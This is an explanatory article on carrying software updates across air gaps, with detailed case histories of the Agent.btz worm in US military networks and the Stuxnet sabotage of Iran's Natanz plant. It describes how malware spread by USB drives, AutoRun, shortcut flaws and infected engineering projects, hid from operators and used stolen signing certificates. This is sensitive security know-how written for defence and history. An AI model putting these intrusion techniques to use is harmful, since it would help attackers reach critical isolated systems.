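# Carrying software updates across air gaps, and the malware that has crossed them

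## Why isolated networks still take in software

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and outside networks, so data crosses only when someone deliberately transfers it. Organisations put air gaps around the systems whose loss would harm them most. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, gives pipelines, power grids, voting systems and the control systems of nuclear centrifuges as examples, and armed forces keep much of their classified work on separate networks for the same reason. Trend Micro, in *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems*, adds machines that stay offline because a connection is unavailable or too expensive.

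Most computers on air-gapped networks run commercial operating systems on commercial hardware, and the makers of both keep finding faults and issuing fixes. Operators who want those fixes have to bring them in from outside, and whatever carries a fix can also carry malware, which is software written to spy on a system or damage it.

### Air gaps and firewalls

The standard technical definition of an air gap comes from Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007). The two systems have no physical connection, and any logical connection between them is not automated, so a person has to move the data. In Shirey's example, two computers stand on opposite sides of a room and someone carries a disk across. The US Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) reprints the same wording from a 2015 US national-security glossary.

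The wording has a weakness, since two machines with no cable between them may still share a wireless network. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the companies that issue web certificates, discussed this in 2022. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes and answers one proposal that would have ruled out electrical, wireless and any other networking, and required both a human act and a transfer device before data could move.

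Read strictly, Shirey's second condition also excludes data diodes, because they can run unattended. A data diode is a hardware link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Practitioners use the term "air gap" more loosely. For example, *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored feature by Sonatype, which sells software-checking tools for isolated networks, lists diodes among the normal ways into an air-gapped environment. Under either definition, no program on the isolated network can open a two-way connection to the outside.

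A firewall, a network device that filters incoming and outgoing data according to a set of rules, gives a weaker guarantee than an air gap. A computer behind a firewall can still send messages towards the internet, which the firewall drops or lets through, so the network remains connected even if the operator blocks nearly everything. The protection therefore depends on the rules being correct, the firewall's own software being sound, and the allowed traffic being harmless.

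Industrial plants can separate their control systems strongly from the office network without an air gap. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Updating Antivirus in an Industrial Control System* (2018) recommends a buffer zone between the two, with each layer exchanging traffic only with the layer next to it. This still allows what the department calls a "daisy chain," in which the update server in the buffer zone automatically fetches files from an office server, which automatically fetches them from the vendor. An air gap rules out such a chain of connections, so somebody has to carry the files across or send them through a purpose-built crossing.

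### The two sides

The connected side is the less trusted network, where staff collect updates, and the isolated side is the protected network that receives them. Practitioners usually call these the "low side" and "high side", referring to sensitivity and trust. The Australian government also uses those terms in guidance such as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Introduction to Cross Domain Solutions* (2018).

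A cross-domain transfer is a controlled movement of data between networks with different levels of trust. A domain is a system, or a group of systems, that operates under one security policy, so the secret networks of two different organisations are separate domains. Systems for these transfers block every flow by default and pass only selected data that conforms to a policy.

Many transfers simply use removable media, such as USB sticks, external disks and optical discs, that people carry by hand. This is informally called "sneaker net". DHS describes the method as common in air-gapped networks, and as more laborious than automatic updating but not prohibitively slow.

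### What has to come in

Security patches are the most urgent import. A patch is software that repairs a vulnerability or improves how a product works, and operating systems, applications and network equipment all need patches. Drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware, must be imported when an operator replaces a disk controller or adds a graphics card, and again when the vendor corrects them. Firmware, the software embedded in equipment, also has flaws that need correcting. Malware signatures, the patterns that a scanner compares with files to recognise known malware, go out of date fastest.

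According to Sonatype, isolated networks now also take in open-source packages, container images (applications bundled with everything they need to run) and the weights of AI models, which classified users run locally because they cannot call a model over the internet. Information about software has to cross as well, because a component that looked harmless when it entered may turn out a month later to have a serious flaw, and the isolated side cannot learn this until someone carries the news in.

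Isolated networks still need security updates because attackers can exploit many software flaws without the internet. Isolation does offer some protection. According to Trend Micro, malware that spreads over the internet cannot, in theory, infect a disconnected device, and a flaw that can be exploited only over the internet is much less dangerous there. But ESET compared the 17 sets of malware known by 2021 to target air-gapped networks and found that more than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' automatic-run feature on USB drives, either to get into the isolated network or to move around inside it. Over the preceding ten years, Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in the way Windows handles shortcut files. A machine without those patches remains vulnerable to infected USB drives that exploit these flaws.

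Old, unpatched flaws also help malware spread once it is inside. Most isolated networks have more than one computer, and an infected machine can use these flaws to reach the others.

*Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, examined the classified networks that hold technical information on US ballistic missile defence. Three of the five locations did not regularly patch known vulnerabilities, and one had still not fixed a vulnerability identified in 2013, according to Data Center Dynamics in *DoD's missile defense data centers*. Not all classified networks are air-gapped in Shirey's sense, so this is evidence about separated networks in general. It suggests that separation does not make staff more disciplined about patching, and may make delay feel safe.

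Eight years later, the same office, now using the department's newer name, Department of War, reviewed 12 of its own reports from 2019 to 2026 (DoW OIG, 2026). It found the same weaknesses recurring across a system of more than 15,000 classified and unclassified networks and cloud environments, and traced patch backlogs to missed testing, deferred approvals and uneven deployment. It also warned that attackers can now target a newly disclosed weakness within hours instead of weeks, and cited an AI model that had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities during testing. If AI finds flaws at that rate, vendors will issue more patches, and more updates will have to be carried into isolated networks.

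An attacker may have a working exploit within hours, which is far shorter than any transfer schedule. If staff carry updates across once a week, a patch published at a random moment waits three and a half days on average for the next crossing, and up to seven. If they do it once a quarter, the average wait is about six weeks and the longest about three months. Checking and testing add to the delay. Sonatype, which has a commercial interest in the claim, also says that repair inside an isolated network can go no faster than the transfers do, but the arithmetic does not depend on its word. The delay is less serious than it would be on a connected network because the attacker still needs a way to get the exploit across the gap.

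Malware scanners on isolated networks can also go out of date. A scanner whose signatures date from March will generally not recognise malware that analysts first catalogued in June, even if connected computers already block it. TechTarget's *Air gapping* attributes this kind of decay to the manual work involved, because administrators have to fetch and install each update themselves and some don't keep up. Security companies also discover new malware largely from reports that their products send automatically, and products on an air-gapped network send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot that lengthens the time before anyone detects malware on such networks.

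Operators also have reasons to update less often. Every crossing is another chance for malware to enter, and updates sometimes break the systems that receive them. DHS reports cases in which industrial applications malfunctioned after an antivirus update. Some fixes are also unnecessary. Sonatype reports finding 47 policy violations in the supporting tools of an open-source flight controller. The most prominent was a critical flaw in a component that the developers used only for testing and that never became part of the finished firmware, so a transfer to fix it would have been wasted. An operator has to weigh the risk of leaving a vulnerability open against the risk of the crossing, and better checks at the crossing make it reasonable to update more often.

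### The path and the contents

Isolating a network controls how software arrives but does not change what the software contains. A vendor's update that already contains malware is just as dangerous when a courier carries it in as when it arrives over the internet.

DHS warns that attackers have broken into or impersonated update servers and planted malware disguised as updates, which users then installed believing they were genuine. Its guidance also cites ZombieZero, a 2014 campaign in which a Chinese company installed malware on handheld scanning devices and in their updates. A buyer who followed the vendor's instructions would have infected the network.

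Official transfers across an air gap are discrete, deliberate events at a controlled point. Sonatype argues that this is true of every arrival, and that operators of connected networks spend heavily to approximate it, but it is less true of removable media. In most of the cases that ESET studied, the attackers first compromised a computer on the connected side. Their malware typically ran there until somebody plugged in a USB drive, then copied itself onto the drive. The person who later carried the drive across had decided to move only documents or an installer.

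### A way in and a way out

An air gap limits what malware can do by cutting the command and control channel, which attackers normally use to send the malware orders and receive data from it. To restore communication, attackers need an offline substitute, and in every case ESET examined they used a USB drive. In about half of those cases the drive only carried stolen data out, while in the others it could also carry commands in.

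Malware that steals data from an isolated network needs a way in and a way for the data to get out. The stick that brought in last month's patches can carry data out if somebody takes it back to the connected side to refill it. Agent.btz, a worm that infected US military networks, was a spying tool of this kind. Sabotage needs only a way in, provided the attackers know the target well enough to build every instruction into the malware beforehand. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* says that Stuxnet, which attacked industrial controllers in Iran, carried all its sabotage functions inside itself, probably because the target computer had no outbound internet access. The dossier labels its attack scenario as speculation based on technical features, but Symantec's later study of an earlier version, *Stuxnet 0.5 Command-and-Control Capabilities*, also describes malware built to work autonomously on isolated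 networks.

Sabotage and theft are harder to separate over a whole campaign, because sabotage can depend on an earlier theft. The dossier's scenario begins with reconnaissance, since the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or an earlier piece of malware may have stolen. A well-guarded return path may therefore hinder sabotage at the reconnaissance stage.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) distinguishes incoming malicious content that threatens the integrity or availability of the protected network from malicious software sent in to leak data back out. Closing the return path prevents the leak even when the inward checks have failed. It does nothing against the first kind of threat, which leaves only the checks on incoming software and any defences the isolated machines have of their own.

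Moving an update across an air gap involves five tasks, in order: choosing the crossing, authenticating the software, scanning it, testing and releasing it, and controlling the return path.

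## Agent.btz and the US military's classified networks

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a program inside a classified military network sending out signals, apparently to get instructions from its makers. The program was Agent.btz, a worm (malware that copies itself from one machine to another). Three years later, Pentagon officials still considered it the most serious breach of their classified systems, according to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post article that drew on interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew the operation.

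The worm had reached SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network), which the Defense and State departments use for classified material below the most sensitive level, and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System), which carries top-secret information to US officials around the world. Nakashima describes networks of this kind as typically air-gapped. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes both as having "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet, so they would not count as air-gapped under the strict definition. The difference matters little for how the worm got in, because every account of its arrival involves a USB drive.

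Agent.btz was already known outside the Pentagon. It had circulated on the internet for months, and in June 2008 it appeared on the military computers of a NATO government. The Finnish security company F-Secure named it as the next in a sequence, after "Agent.bty".

### How the worm spread

Agent.btz depended on AutoRun, a Windows feature that starts a program from a disc or drive when someone inserts it. Windows reads a small instruction file on the drive to find the program. The feature was meant to let installation discs start by themselves.

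According to MITRE's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, the worm copied itself to each USB drive plugged into an infected computer and wrote an instruction file next to the copy. When the user moved the drive to a second computer with AutoRun switched on, Windows read the file and started the worm without the user choosing to run a program. F-Secure describes the same cycle for AutoRun worms in general, and its *Worm:W32/Agent.BTZ* adds that this one restarted whenever the computer did, so it was ready for the next drive.

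The worm also recorded the user's name, the computer's network addresses and the addresses of the servers that the computer relied on. It stored this information, with a log of its own activity, in a file called thumb.dd that it created on every USB drive connected to the machine. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, explained in a 2014 analysis that the drive held whatever the worm could not send directly over the internet. If someone plugged that drive into another infected computer, the worm copied thumb.dd onto that computer. Details of an isolated machine could therefore travel from drive to drive until they reached a machine with an internet connection.

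Finally, the worm tried to download more code from a web address. *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives* (Shachtman, 2008), a Wired article, quotes Ryan Olson of the security firm iDefense as saying that the code "could be pretty much anything". The worm could not steal documents without this step, because it needed instructions on which files to take and how to send them. It could not fetch those instructions from a machine with no route to the internet, but it kept sending requests for them. The NSA found the worm through these requests.

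No step in this sequence attacked the boundary between the networks. AutoRun was working as Microsoft had designed it, although Kaspersky calls the feature a vulnerability, which newer versions of Windows have closed. Olson pointed out that worms had spread similarly on floppy disks since the early 1990s, and administrators in 2008 could already have blocked this one by switching AutoRun off.

### Accounts of the first infection

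William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the incident in August 2010 in *Defending a New Domain*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Lynn (2010), it began when someone inserted a flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive. The code loaded itself onto a network run by Central Command, the headquarters for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems.

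A month later, in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, Lynn said that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to Garamone (2010) in *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*. He was describing a manual cross-domain transfer by someone doing a routine job.

Nakashima's sources thought the worm probably came from outside the military. In their scenario, a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan, where the largest number of infections occurred, used a thumb drive at an internet café and later put it into a classified machine. One former official was fairly confident that somebody had gone to a public kiosk and done "something they shouldn't have", and did not think an intruder had got inside the network.

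The two accounts differ on the place and, more importantly, on intent. Lynn describes a drive that a spy agency had prepared, while the café scenario requires only a careless user and a worm already spreading on public computers. Both could be true if the agency had planted the worm in cafés that soldiers used, but no official has publicly said so. Investigators never settled the matter. They retrieved thousands of thumb drives, many of them infected, and spent months looking for the first infected one before concluding that the task was too complicated. Lynn's version carries the authority of his office, but he declined to go beyond his essay when Shachtman asked about the forensic evidence.

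In a popular version of the story, the drive was lying in a car park at a US base in the Middle East. We Are The Mighty, a website about military life, presents this as fact, but neither Lynn nor Nakashima mentions a car park. Kaspersky quoted the story from an online encyclopaedia but said it did not know whether it was accurate, having heard several others. No named witness or official document supports the car park story, so it is best left out of the history.

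GigaLaw's *Russian Virus Blamed for Attack on U.S. Military* (2014) gives a figure of at least 400,000 infected computers. That figure came from Costin Raiu, Kaspersky's director of research, and covers computers across Russia and Europe on which the company's antivirus software detected the worm. Kaspersky's yearly counts fell from 63,021 users in 2011 to 13,832 in 2013, and the United States was not among the ten most affected countries in any of those years. These counts include only machines that run Kaspersky's products, so they provide no information about the damage to classified US networks.

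The military itself may never have had a total. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, which was then responsible for defending military networks, told a conference that he had asked how many computers were on the network and how they were configured, and could not get an answer in over a month.

### Operation Buckshot Yankee

The military called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. Agent.btz kept sending requests for instructions, so the NSA team first tried to answer them with an order to shut down. On 25 October, the day after they alerted the agency's director, the analysts took a server by truck to a nearby office of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Defense Department's long-distance networks. There they started a program that recognised the requests and replied, and the worm on the test server went dormant.

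Removing the worm everywhere else took far longer. Staff had to take individual computers offline, clean them and reformat their hard drives. Meanwhile, an NSA unit that normally spies on foreign networks searched outside the military's systems for new variants so that defenders could prepare for them. The military's offensive cyber unit also proposed ways to disable the worm on other people's networks, including some abroad. Senior officials refused because Agent.btz looked like espionage rather than an outright attack.

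In November 2008 Strategic Command banned removable media across the Defense Department. According to Shachtman's 2008 report, the ban covered thumb drives, CDs, flash cards, external hard drives and floppy disks on both the secret and unclassified networks. IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* adds digital cameras, hand-held computers and printers.

The order was unpopular with officers in the field, where bandwidth was often scarce and troops considered the networks unreliable. Many used the drives to download combat imagery or share after-action reports. Many officers in Iraq and Afghanistan wore drives loaded with crucial information on lanyards around their necks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*, published that November.

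Shachtman reports that the clean-up took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go effort. According to Nakashima, new infections had subsided by early 2009, so much of that time presumably went into finding and cleaning machines that were already infected. Chilton's unanswered questions suggest that the work was slow partly because staff could not easily clean computers that nobody had listed.

The ban lasted about 15 months in its full form. On 12 February 2010 Strategic Command allowed a limited return to flash drives, under conditions that Garamone (2010), in *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans*, set out for the American Forces Press Service:

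- Units could use the drives only for essential missions, and a designated authority in each command had to approve it.
- The government had to have bought the drive and entered it in an inventory. Personal drives stayed forbidden.
- Nobody could plug a military drive into a non-government computer without authorisation.
- Strategic Command supplied kits of hardware and software that scanned and filtered the media, beginning with units in Afghanistan.
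- Auditors would check randomly selected users and drives.

The Army kept its own ban until it had prepared its networks. A separate order later in 2010 banned writing to removable media on classified machines to address leaks by insiders.

Buckshot Yankee also helped to create US Cyber Command, which put the defence of military networks and the military's offensive cyber units under one commander. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the change in June 2009, and the command began work in May 2010. General Keith Alexander, the NSA director who became its first head, called the operation "a great catalyst". Shachtman reports that Pentagon leaders were already considering such a merger before November 2008, so the episode probably brought forward a decision they would have reached anyway, although some accounts treat the worm as the cause.

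### Foreign spies or a common worm

Some of the troops who worked on the clean-up doubted that a foreign government was responsible. They told Shachtman that months of forensic work had not established where the malware came from. "The code was used by Russian hackers before. But who knows?" one officer said.

The worm's quality also raised doubts about whether an intelligence service had sent it. Agent.btz belonged to the SillyFDC family, which dated from 2005 and which the security company Symantec rated a very low risk in 2007. An intelligence service might be expected to use something better, and something that could report back from a network with almost no internet connection. Lynn replied that the worm had been "tied to a foreign intelligence service". He agreed that it was not the most capable threat, but argued that the damage it had done showed why the Pentagon needed a new strategy.

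Stewart and Wolf reported for Reuters in June 2011 that experts inside and outside the US government strongly suspected Russian intelligence, though the experts did not explain why. Jeffrey Carr, a consultant on Russian and Chinese cyber strategy, told the reporters that the sample he had seen showed signs of Chinese origin, but that a Russian operator might have chosen such code on purpose. Russia called the accusation "groundless". Some former officials who spoke to Nakashima thought that organised criminals could have written the worm to steal anything they could sell, or that others had adapted code of Russian origin. Other former officials were certain that its makers had targeted the Defense Department.

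Since then, technical evidence has strengthened the case that spies were responsible. Kaspersky found in 2014 that Turla, an espionage program also known as Snake, used the same log file names and encryption key as Agent.btz. The company did not consider this proof, because researchers had published the key in 2008 and anyone could have copied it. ESET (2020) treats Agent.btz as the first version of ComRAT, a remote-control tool that the Turla group developed over many years, and dates its release to about 2007. MITRE's *ComRAT* (2017) describes ComRAT only as a suspected descendant of Agent.btz.

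In December 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security publicly listed Agent.btz among the names they associated with Russia's civilian and military intelligence services. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware, includes a May 2023 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA titled *Hunting Russian Intelligence "Snake" Malware*.

This evidence is stronger on who wrote the worm than on whether they meant it for the Pentagon. Agent.btz copied itself to any drive it encountered, and Russia had more detections than any other country in each year that Kaspersky counted. In November 2008 defense officials told the Los Angeles Times that the software was apparently designed to target military networks. But the same article reported that it had circulated on non-government computers for months, and that the military did not know whether its designers were targeting the troops in Iraq and Afghanistan.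 A spy agency could well have released a worm to collect whatever it found and reached the Pentagon's networks by luck. The doubters' argument from the worm's poor quality would then be much weaker, since a crude worm can search widely with little effort.

### Whether any data left

Lynn wrote that the worm had set up a position from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, and that it was "poised" to deliver operational plans. Later retellings dropped the conditional. Threatpost, a security news site, wrongly attributed to Lynn the claim that the data "was then transferred" abroad.

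The officials who spoke to Nakashima said no evidence had emerged that Agent.btz ever communicated with a controlling computer or delivered secret documents to an enemy. This is plausible because the networks were isolated, so the worm could not easily fetch the instructions it needed to choose and send files. But an officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the worm had taken, whether the information got out, and who received it.

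The thumb.dd file could have caused a smaller leak. If a drive picked up the file on a classified machine and was then plugged into an infected computer with an internet connection, it would have delivered user names and network addresses to that computer, and the worm could have sent them on from there. A search of network traffic on the classified side would not have revealed this. Nobody has shown that such a leak happened. Kaspersky estimated that tens of thousands of drives around the world had held a thumb.dd file, and it found that Red October, a later espionage program, searched USB drives for these files, so someone evidently thought they were worth collecting. The files held information about systems that would help an attacker plan a further intrusion. Stealing documents was left to the code that the worm tried to download. Later USB espionage tools carried documents out on the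 drive itself.

### The hand-carried route

In both accounts of the first infection, a person with legitimate access plugged a drive into a classified machine during ordinary work. The attackers did not have to break through the boundary, because users carried data across it every day. Lynn's essay describes new defences where military networks meet the open internet, but these would not have detected a drive being plugged into a laptop inside the networks. He also called for teams to hunt for intruders inside the networks, which is closer to how the NSA caught the worm.

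The February 2010 restriction on non-government computers would have blocked the café route if users had obeyed it. It would not have stopped the transfer that Lynn described in New York, in which the drive moved between two of the department's own networks. An official, inventoried drive can pick up a worm on the unclassified network as easily as a private one. In that case, protection comes from scanning the drive and switching off AutoRun on the machine that receives it.

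The same weakness applies to software updates carried on USB drives. Agent.btz added its own files to the drive and left the user's files unaltered, so the drive could infect the isolated network even if the installer on it was exactly what the vendor had published. To find the worm, staff would have had to check everything on the drive, not just the installer, and ask which computers it had been plugged into before.

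## Stuxnet and Iran's enrichment programme

Stuxnet was a worm built to sabotage uranium enrichment at Natanz in Iran. Unlike Agent.btz, it could also travel inside the engineering files that technicians exchange.

The security company VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June 2010. By the end of September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Symantec counted them by monitoring traffic to the attackers' command and control servers, so the figure leaves out infected machines without a route to the internet, including the ones the attackers most wanted to reach.

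### Offline computers that program machines

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs equipment, for example by opening valves or setting the speed of motors. Engineers write its program on an ordinary Windows computer and load it onto the controller over a data cable. They can then unplug the computer, and the controller keeps running the program. Stuxnet attacked Siemens controllers, which engineers program with Siemens software called Step 7.

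According to Symantec, many of these Windows computers are not connected to the internet or even to the plant's internal network, and operators often move data to and from them on removable drives. The attackers could therefore reach a controller without a network connection by infecting a Windows computer that an engineer would later plug into it.

The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet interfered only with controllers connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Tehran. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a Symantec study by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that the oldest known version checked for equipment labels matching the known layout of Natanz, with 15 stages and 164 centrifuges in each cascade (a linked group of centrifuges). Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) left open whether the target was Natanz or Fordow, another Iranian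 site, but it did not cover version 0.5, which matches Natanz most closely.

### Infected project files

Version 0.5 spread only through Step 7 project files. A project is a folder that holds a controller's program and a description of the equipment it runs, and engineers pass these folders between offices, suppliers and plants. Someone submitted a copy of this version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, two years after the attackers registered its command and control addresses.

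When a user plugged a removable drive into an infected computer, Stuxnet added itself to any Step 7 project archives on the drive. It also infected projects on the computer's disk, which staff might email to colleagues. When an engineer opened an infected project on another computer, a flaw in the Siemens software made it load Stuxnet too. McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 exploited no flaw in Windows. It could still infect a computer that had every Microsoft patch installed and AutoRun switched off.

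Every later version kept this route but skipped projects that nobody had used for three and a half years, presumably because engineers were unlikely to open them again. In a separate note, Symantec advised engineers to be wary of files from internet forums, but thought the most likely source of an infected project was a trusted party whose systems already had Stuxnet. It also warned that restoring an infected project from a backup could reinfect a cleaned machine.

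### From AutoRun to the shortcut flaw

The June 2009 version added a second way of using USB drives, the AutoRun feature that Agent.btz had depended on. In March 2010 the attackers replaced this with an exploit for a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, which are small files that point to a program or document. Windows draws a shortcut's icon whenever a user opens the folder that contains it, and the flaw allowed a specially made shortcut to run code at that moment. Viewing the drive's contents was enough to run the code, even with AutoRun switched off.

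Microsoft patched the flaw on 2 August 2010, five months after the attackers built the first version of Stuxnet that used it. Some criminals had known of the flaw for longer. Symantec found that a variant of Zlob, another family of malware, was using it in November 2008.

Stuxnet also hid its files on the USB drive from anyone who viewed the drive on an infected computer. It deleted itself from a drive once that drive had infected three computers. These measures probably served to delay discovery. Symantec thought that the worm spread through most of an organisation over the local network, then travelled by USB drive to a programming computer that was never connected to that network.

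### Spreading and updating inside a site

From June 2009 Stuxnet could also spread between networked computers. It could copy itself to shared folders, or exploit a flaw in the Windows print service or an older one in Windows file sharing. It could also log in to the database servers of WinCC, Siemens's plant-monitoring software, because Siemens had built the same password into every copy.

A security magazine published details of the print flaw in April 2009, but Microsoft did not patch it until September 2010. Microsoft had already fixed the file-sharing flaw in 2008. Stuxnet tried to exploit that flaw only on computers whose antivirus signatures dated from before January 2009, presumably to avoid scanners that would recognise the attack. When the attackers compiled the first version with this attack in June 2009, those signatures were almost six months old or older, and by March 2010 they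 were more than a year old, which can happen on an isolated computer.

Infected computers on the same local network also updated one another. They compared versions of Stuxnet, and the newer copy replaced the older one. Version 0.5 could already do this, although it could not infect new machines over the network. McDonald and colleagues point out that the attackers needed to get only one new copy onto an isolated network, for example on a USB drive, and the other infected machines could then pick it up. Operators distribute legitimate patches in much the same way, carrying one copy across by hand and distributing it from an internal server. A newer copy of Stuxnet could also arrive inside an infected project.

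| Version | Date | Carried by hand | Spread over the local network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007 | Step 7 projects | None (updates only) |
| 1.001 | Compiled 22 June 2009 | Step 7 projects, AutoRun | Shared folders, two Windows flaws, WinCC servers |
| 1.100 | Compiled 1 March 2010 | Step 7 projects, shortcut flaw | As version 1.001 |
| 1.101 | Compiled 14 April 2010 | Step 7 projects, shortcut flaw | As version 1.001 |

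The *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, lists the same main routes for the versions known in 2010. It adds that compressed project folders could also carry the infection.

### What the infection logs recorded

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added a record to its own configuration data. The record gave the time, the computer's name and its network domain, which often identifies the organisation that owns the computer. The 2010 versions also stored the computer's network address. Stuxnet carried the whole list with it when it spread, so a copy from the fifth computer in a chain listed the four before it.

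By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 distinct samples of the 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet. Its analysts traced the list of infected computers in each sample back to the first entry and found 10 initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Those 10 led to about 12,000 infections across 1,800 domain names.

Symantec did not name the five organisations, but Kaspersky did in 2014, after studying more than 2,000 files and matching the domain names to Iranian companies. The table uses Symantec's dates to show how long after compilation each version first infected a computer at each company.

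| Organisation, as Kaspersky identified it | June 2009 version | March 2010 version | April 2010 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic, industrial automation | 12 hours | – | 11 days |
| Behpajooh, industrial automation | 6 days | 22 days | 28 days |
| Neda, industrial automation | 14 days | – | – |
| Control-Gostar Jahed, industrial automation | 26 days | – | – |
| "Kala", probably Kala Electric, centrifuge development | – | – | 26 to 27 days (three computers) |

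Kaspersky had no doubt about Neda but was less sure about Kala Electric, because "Kala" could also have meant Kala Naft, another company under sanctions. It preferred Kala Electric partly because that company was a logical target. The dates are also uncertain. Symantec warned that time zones and wrongly set clocks could distort them, and its date for the worm reaching Control-Gostar Jahed differs from Kaspersky's by 12 days.

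Kaspersky argued that the shortest interval, 12 hours, almost completely ruled out a USB stick as the source of the first infection, because nobody could have taken one from the worm's developers to Isfahan so quickly. But only the file had to travel that fast, so the interval is consistent with either a USB stick or a remote installation. Someone in Iran could have received the file over the internet and copied it to a stick, or an attacker who already controlled a computer at Foolad Technic could have installed it remotely.

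At Kala, three computers became infected on the same day. Symantec concluded that someone had put the same infected USB key into all three. Two of the recorded infection times are 17 seconds apart, which is fast for one person moving a key between machines, though the clocks may not have agreed. Kaspersky was confident that email had not been the main route, since at least two of the machines appeared to be servers.

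Symantec's Liam O Murchu concluded from the logs that every Stuxnet infection began outside Natanz, according to Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*. Early accounts had held that the worm escaped from the plant and then spread around the world. Kaspersky traced the worldwide spread mainly to Behpajooh. On 24 April 2010 the worm passed from there to a network that Kaspersky thought probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. It then spread through the steelmaker's links to other companies, reaching thousands of machines within a few months. The March 2010 version, which infected only Behpajooh directly, accounts for 69 per cent of the infections that Symantec traced.

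Symantec acknowledged that the samples are a small and uneven share of all copies. They cover only the versions from 2009 and 2010. A copy that entered an isolated network and stayed there would probably never have reached an analyst, so the logs are good evidence of where the attackers started but not of how the worm made its final crossing.

### Sabotage without outside orders

The attackers had no reliable way to send orders into the plant, so they relied on the worm's own code to recognise the right equipment, choose when to act and hide the result from the operators. They could send new code to connected machines through Stuxnet's command and control servers, but Symantec never saw them send any additional programs that way.

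The worm replaced the part of Step 7 that passes data between the Windows computer and the controller, which let it insert its own instructions into the controller's program. When an engineer read the program back on the infected computer, the replacement part left those instructions out, so the engineer saw nothing wrong.

The sabotage changed between versions. Version 0.5 waited about a month for the enrichment process to run steadily and recorded normal readings. It then closed valves in up to six of the plant's 18 cascades while playing those readings back. McDonald and colleagues say this would have seriously damaged the centrifuges. The later versions interfered with centrifuge speeds. Symantec calculated that they watched the frequency converters for about 13 days under normal conditions, waited two more hours and then sent their own commands.

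Because the attackers wrote everything in advance, they could correct a mistake only by getting another copy inside. This also explains how the worm could spread so widely but have such a narrow target, since the sabotage code did nothing on a computer connected to the wrong controllers.

Analysts know much more about what Stuxnet's attackers meant to do than about how much damage the worm did. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether version 0.5 had succeeded, but thought the attackers' change of method suggested that it had not fully met their goals. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a detailed analysis of the sabotage code, cautions that nobody has published how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems international inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

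### Two stolen certificates

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software, which shows that the holder of a particular key approved it. A certificate links that key to a named company. Stuxnet installed two drivers on each computer, one to start the worm whenever Windows started and another to hide its files on USB drives. The earliest sample that Symantec saw, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed a driver with a valid certificate belonging to Realtek Semiconductor, a chip maker.

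According to Symantec, the attackers wanted to avoid suspicion. A driver with a hardware company's signature looks like thousands of legitimate drivers, both to security software and to an administrator who checks the publisher's name. The signature was technically valid because the attackers had used Realtek's real key, but Realtek had not approved the software.

Verisign revoked the Realtek certificate on 16 July 2010, almost six months after the attackers first used it. The next day ESET identified another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate from JMicron Technology, which Verisign revoked on 22 July. The signatures had therefore appeared valid for most of the period in which the worm spread fastest, and an isolated computer would not have detected the revocations until someone brought in an updated revocation list.

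Nobody has publicly established how the attackers obtained the keys. Because the two companies are close together, Symantec conjectured that someone might have entered both premises and stolen them, but an intruder could also have copied the keys over a network.

### Contractors or a recruited agent

There are two accounts of how Stuxnet got into Natanz. In the first, suppliers brought it in without knowing. Symantec proposed this as one possibility, alongside a willing insider, in an attack scenario it called speculation. The journalist Kim Zetter went further in her 2014 book *Countdown to Zero Day*. According to *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes* (Goodin, 2014), she wrote that the worm entered by first infecting four companies that did contracting work at the plant, which are the four automation companies in the table above. Ralph Langner, quoted by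 Schneier in *More on Stuxnet*, argued that instead of trying to get through the plant's firewalls and data diodes, the attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security and sooner or later carried their own mobile devices and USB sticks on site.

The logs support part of this account. The attackers chose five organisations close to Iran's industrial or nuclear work and attacked two of them again. But they may also have wanted information from those organisations. Stuxnet collected information about Step 7 projects, and Kaspersky thought Foolad Technic was an exceptionally interesting source of data on Iranian industry. In Kaspersky's logs, the infection at Neda never left the company. Some of the five may have served mainly as sources of plans.

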